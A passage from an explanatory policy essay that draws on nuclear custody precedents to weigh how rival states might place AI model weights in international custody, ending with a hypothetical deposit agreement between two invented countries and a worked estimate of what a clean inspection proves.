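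Acting early also means acting on less evidence. Governments took up atomic control after bombs had destroyed two cities, and Chesterman notes that AI has produced no comparably visible harm. Trager added that nobody could be sure which controls AI would need, because nobody knew what it would be able to do.

A late start on AI custody can help if rivals have become near-equals by then. In 1946 the United States had all the bombs, so an even exchange was nearly impossible. Two countries with similar models have similar things to give up, so they may reach an agreement more easily than a leader and a country that is catching up, as long as neither expects to pull ahead soon.

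### Balance what each side gives up

The 1946 plan would have had the Soviet Union reveal its uranium deposits long before the United States gave up any bombs. MIRI's suggested stages avoid this by having the United States and China take the same steps together. The two countries would start with a joint declaration and then exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems. The reports would give the locations of data centres but leave out weights and algorithms. Limits on training and inspections of chips would come later.

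Identical steps can still burden countries unequally. The United States has far more computing capacity than China, so a common limit on training would keep more American chips from their intended use. China has less capacity to spare, so it would suffer more if somebody used the list of data centres to sabotage one. The list also has the same fault as the map of Soviet uranium, because a country that leaves the agreement cannot take back the information its rival already has.

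AI also changes quickly enough to make deposits at different stages unequal. Suppose Arden deposits its best model in January, and its rival promises to deposit an equally good one in July. By then, a model of that standard may be free to download, so the rival would give up almost nothing. The two countries would have to deposit their models at the same time.

Patell and Guest describe two related problems with promises about AI. A penalty that looks severe now may seem trivial to a country that AI has since made much richer, and a later government may not share the intentions of the one that signed. Both problems get worse the longer an agreement takes to carry out, which is a reason to prefer short agreements that the parties can renew.

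### Settle the release rule first

In 1982, the experts could not agree on a rule for releasing plutonium from custody. Iran's 2010 uranium swap had a clear release rule but still collapsed. A clear rule helps governments understand what they are agreeing to, but they may still not want custody.

Writers on AI have barely begun to draft such rules. Patell and Guest leave open when deposited resources would be returned, and they also raise the risk that a depositor might steal its resources back.

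A custodian that kept the weights and only let people send questions to the model would need a rule for use rather than release. Such a rule is probably harder to set, though it sounds easier. Suppose Arden asks a model in the vault to find flaws in the software that runs its power stations, and a rival country uses the same software. Arden could use the answer to repair its own stations or to attack its rival's, and would word the question the same way in either case.

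A custodian of weights might have to judge an owner's intentions thousands of times a day, compared with perhaps a few times a year for a custodian of plutonium. The custodian of weights would also see every question put to the model, which few governments would accept for defence work. One partial solution is to send any flaw the model finds to the software's maker as well as to Arden. Arden would still get its repair, but could use the flaw for an attack only until the maker fixed it and the rival installed the fix.

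### Offer access in return

The IAEA helps countries that renounce nuclear weapons with nuclear power, medicine and farming. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the charity Longview Philanthropy, told CyberScoop that this help is the main reason most of them are enthusiastic about the agency. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, proposed a similar bargain for AI, in which countries that accepted controls would get easier access to powerful models for peaceful work. Belfield and MIRI would offer access to chips instead.

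Robichaud doubted that the bargain would work for AI. Nuclear power takes a lot of capital and expertise, which the IAEA helps countries acquire, and he saw no sign that the market would fail to supply AI as it had nuclear power. His objection has become stronger since 2023, because a country can download a model a few months behind the best without promising anything in return. Assured access would attract that country only if those few months mattered, as they might for defending its banks against hackers.

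A supplier can also cut off a remote AI service at any moment and with immediate effect, whereas a reactor can run for months on the fuel already in it after deliveries stop. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) therefore advises governments to keep lawfully obtained weights, and the means to run them, as a fallback. Even the supply of open-weight models is uncertain, since the United States has considered restricting access to Chinese ones. But the more countries keep their own copies of weights, the less a custodian could control.

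An international body might still be useful, though it would look different from the bank in Kazakhstan. A body that wanted to guarantee access to a fairly good model could download one for free, but it would have to pay for computing. *Sovereign by necessity?* stresses that weights alone are not enough for a fallback. The equivalent of a fuel bank would be a reserve of chips in a neutral country, which members could use if their normal supplier cut them off. Like the bank, it would be useful insurance for small countries, but it would not persuade a country that wanted its own leading model not to train one.

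### Begin with what holders value least

Most successful transfers of nuclear material involved material the owner did not want. The obvious counterpart in AI is a retired model, which a company has replaced and no longer sells.

The parallel fails because a retired model is usually of little interest to anyone else. Kazakhstan had no use for its uranium, but somebody else could have made bombs from it. By the time better models have made an old one commercially worthless, several other developers can usually match it, so locking it up would protect very little.

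Models that are dangerous but of little use to their owners would make better first deposits. Developers often keep versions for testing that have never learned to refuse requests, and a company might train a model, find it too dangerous to sell and put it aside. Depositing such models would also let the custodian test its locks, keys and return procedures, with little disruption to their owners, before anyone trusted it with a model they relied on.

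### Companies hold the weights

Truman could offer to give up American atomic bombs because his government owned them. The best American AI models belong to private companies, so a president who offered to place them in international custody would be offering property the government doesn't own. Chesterman notes that industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that a Stanford index counted for 2022.

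The president would therefore need a new law, the companies' consent, or a compulsory purchase. MIRI considers compulsory purchase for chips, since the US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays fair compensation. The price of a leading model would be hard to set, because the model might bring in most of a company's income, but only until the next one replaced it.

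Ownership also affects what a government can honestly promise. A finance ministry knows roughly how much gold is in its vault. A government that signed an agreement on weights would depend on a company's engineers to tell it how many copies existed and to delete them, so it could break the agreement without knowing.

International organisations have little experience of dealing with companies directly. In 2024 the UN General Assembly passed its first resolution on AI regulation, which merely "encourages the private sector to adhere" to the law. Chesterman raises the possibility of governments taking over the most powerful AI companies, as Britain took over the East India Company's territories and armies in 1858, but sees no appetite for it.

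Nationalisation would make it clear who could sign an agreement, but it could also alarm rivals. The alarm might be limited, because foreign governments may not distinguish much between private and state-owned developers anyway. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites research finding that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American power.

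Belfield answers that only five to ten companies matter and that all of them need advanced chips, so governments can make access to chips conditional on good behaviour. That gives governments strong control over future training but weaker control over weights that a company already has.

Euratom is the closest nuclear precedent for an international body owning material that companies hold. Power companies accepted Euratom's ownership because they kept the fuel and could still use it and profit from it. AI companies might accept custody of their weights on similar terms, but if they kept working copies to sell, the custodian would have no more control than Euratom does.

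### A deposit agreement between Arden and Tavia

Suppose that Arden and Tavia, the invented countries from earlier examples, are now rivals in AI. A company in each has trained a model far better than any public one at finding flaws in software. Both governments want to keep the models off the market for a year while engineers repair the most important programs. They agree to deposit the weights in a vault in a neutral country, under a director whom both accept. The vault encrypts each model, and decrypting it requires both the part of the key that the owner keeps and the part that the director keeps.

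| Clause | Nuclear source |
|---|---|
| 1. Both companies deposit their weights on the same day and delete all other copies. | Eisenhower's proposal for joint deposits, 1953 |
| 2. Each company still owns its model. | Tehran Declaration, 2010 |
| 3. Each government pays its company monthly while the model is in the vault. | American purchase of Russian uranium, paid for delivery by delivery |
| 4. The host country may not seize a model or block its return. | Kazakhstan's agreement with the IAEA, 2015 |
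| 5. Owners may question their models only to repair software, and the director sends each flaw to the software's maker. | The fuel bank's rule that buyers may only make reactor fuel |
| 6. The director must return a model after a year, or at once if the vault has been out of service for 14 days. There is no vote. | The deadline in the Tehran Declaration, and the fuel bank's Director General |
| 7. The director may not return a model while a question about its owner's compliance is open. | The fuel bank's safeguards conditions |
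| 8. Either country may request a special inspection of a suspected site. | Soviet proposals of June 1947 |
| 9. If inspectors find a hidden copy, the other country gets its own model back immediately. | The right of return in the Tehran Declaration |

In June a fault shuts the vault down. On the fifteenth day Arden asks for its model, which clause 6 entitles it to receive. That afternoon, Tavia says it suspects Arden of keeping a copy and requests inspections of three data centres. Because Arden's compliance is now an open question, clause 7 obliges the director to refuse. When the inspectors finish, Tavia can name three more sites and prolong the refusal. Repeated accusations could block a release under the fuel bank's conditions in the same way.

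The two countries could fix this by blocking a return only after a finding against the owner, or by closing each inspection after ten days unless it had produced evidence. Either change would make it easier for a country that was cheating to get its model back. Arden would have to decide whether an unjust refusal worried it more than the risk of Tavia cheating.

A refusal would hurt Arden less than losing its plutonium would. If its company took 90 days to train the model and still has the data, programs and chips, it can train another in about 90 days. This makes signing less risky for Arden, but it also means the vault protects Tavia for only about three months if Arden decides to leave.

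Suppose the vault works perfectly, but an engineer at Tavia's company has kept a copy of the weights on a drive in a safe. The copy would not appear in the vault's accounts. In August, Arden's intelligence service hears a rumour and puts the chance of a hidden copy at 30%. Arden requests an inspection under clause 8, and the inspectors check every machine at the sites Arden has named but find nothing.

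The result should hardly reassure Arden. If a search like this had a 5% chance of finding a hidden copy, Arden should lower its estimate only from 30% to 29%:

(0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70) = 0.29

A clean inspection of plutonium cans, with a 90% chance of exposing a theft, would reduce the same suspicion from 30% to about 4%.

Arden cannot use clause 9 because nobody has found anything. Arden may also realise that Tavia has just as much reason to suspect it. Each government would then be tempted to keep a secret copy as insurance, and the vault would hold two models that both countries could still use in private.

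The agreement would still have some effect, because neither company could sell its model or publish the weights without revealing that it had cheated. Criminals would have to wait for somebody else to produce an equivalent. Published models have been catching up fast enough that a year is probably too long to count on, so Arden and Tavia would do better to agree on six months and spend that time repairing software.
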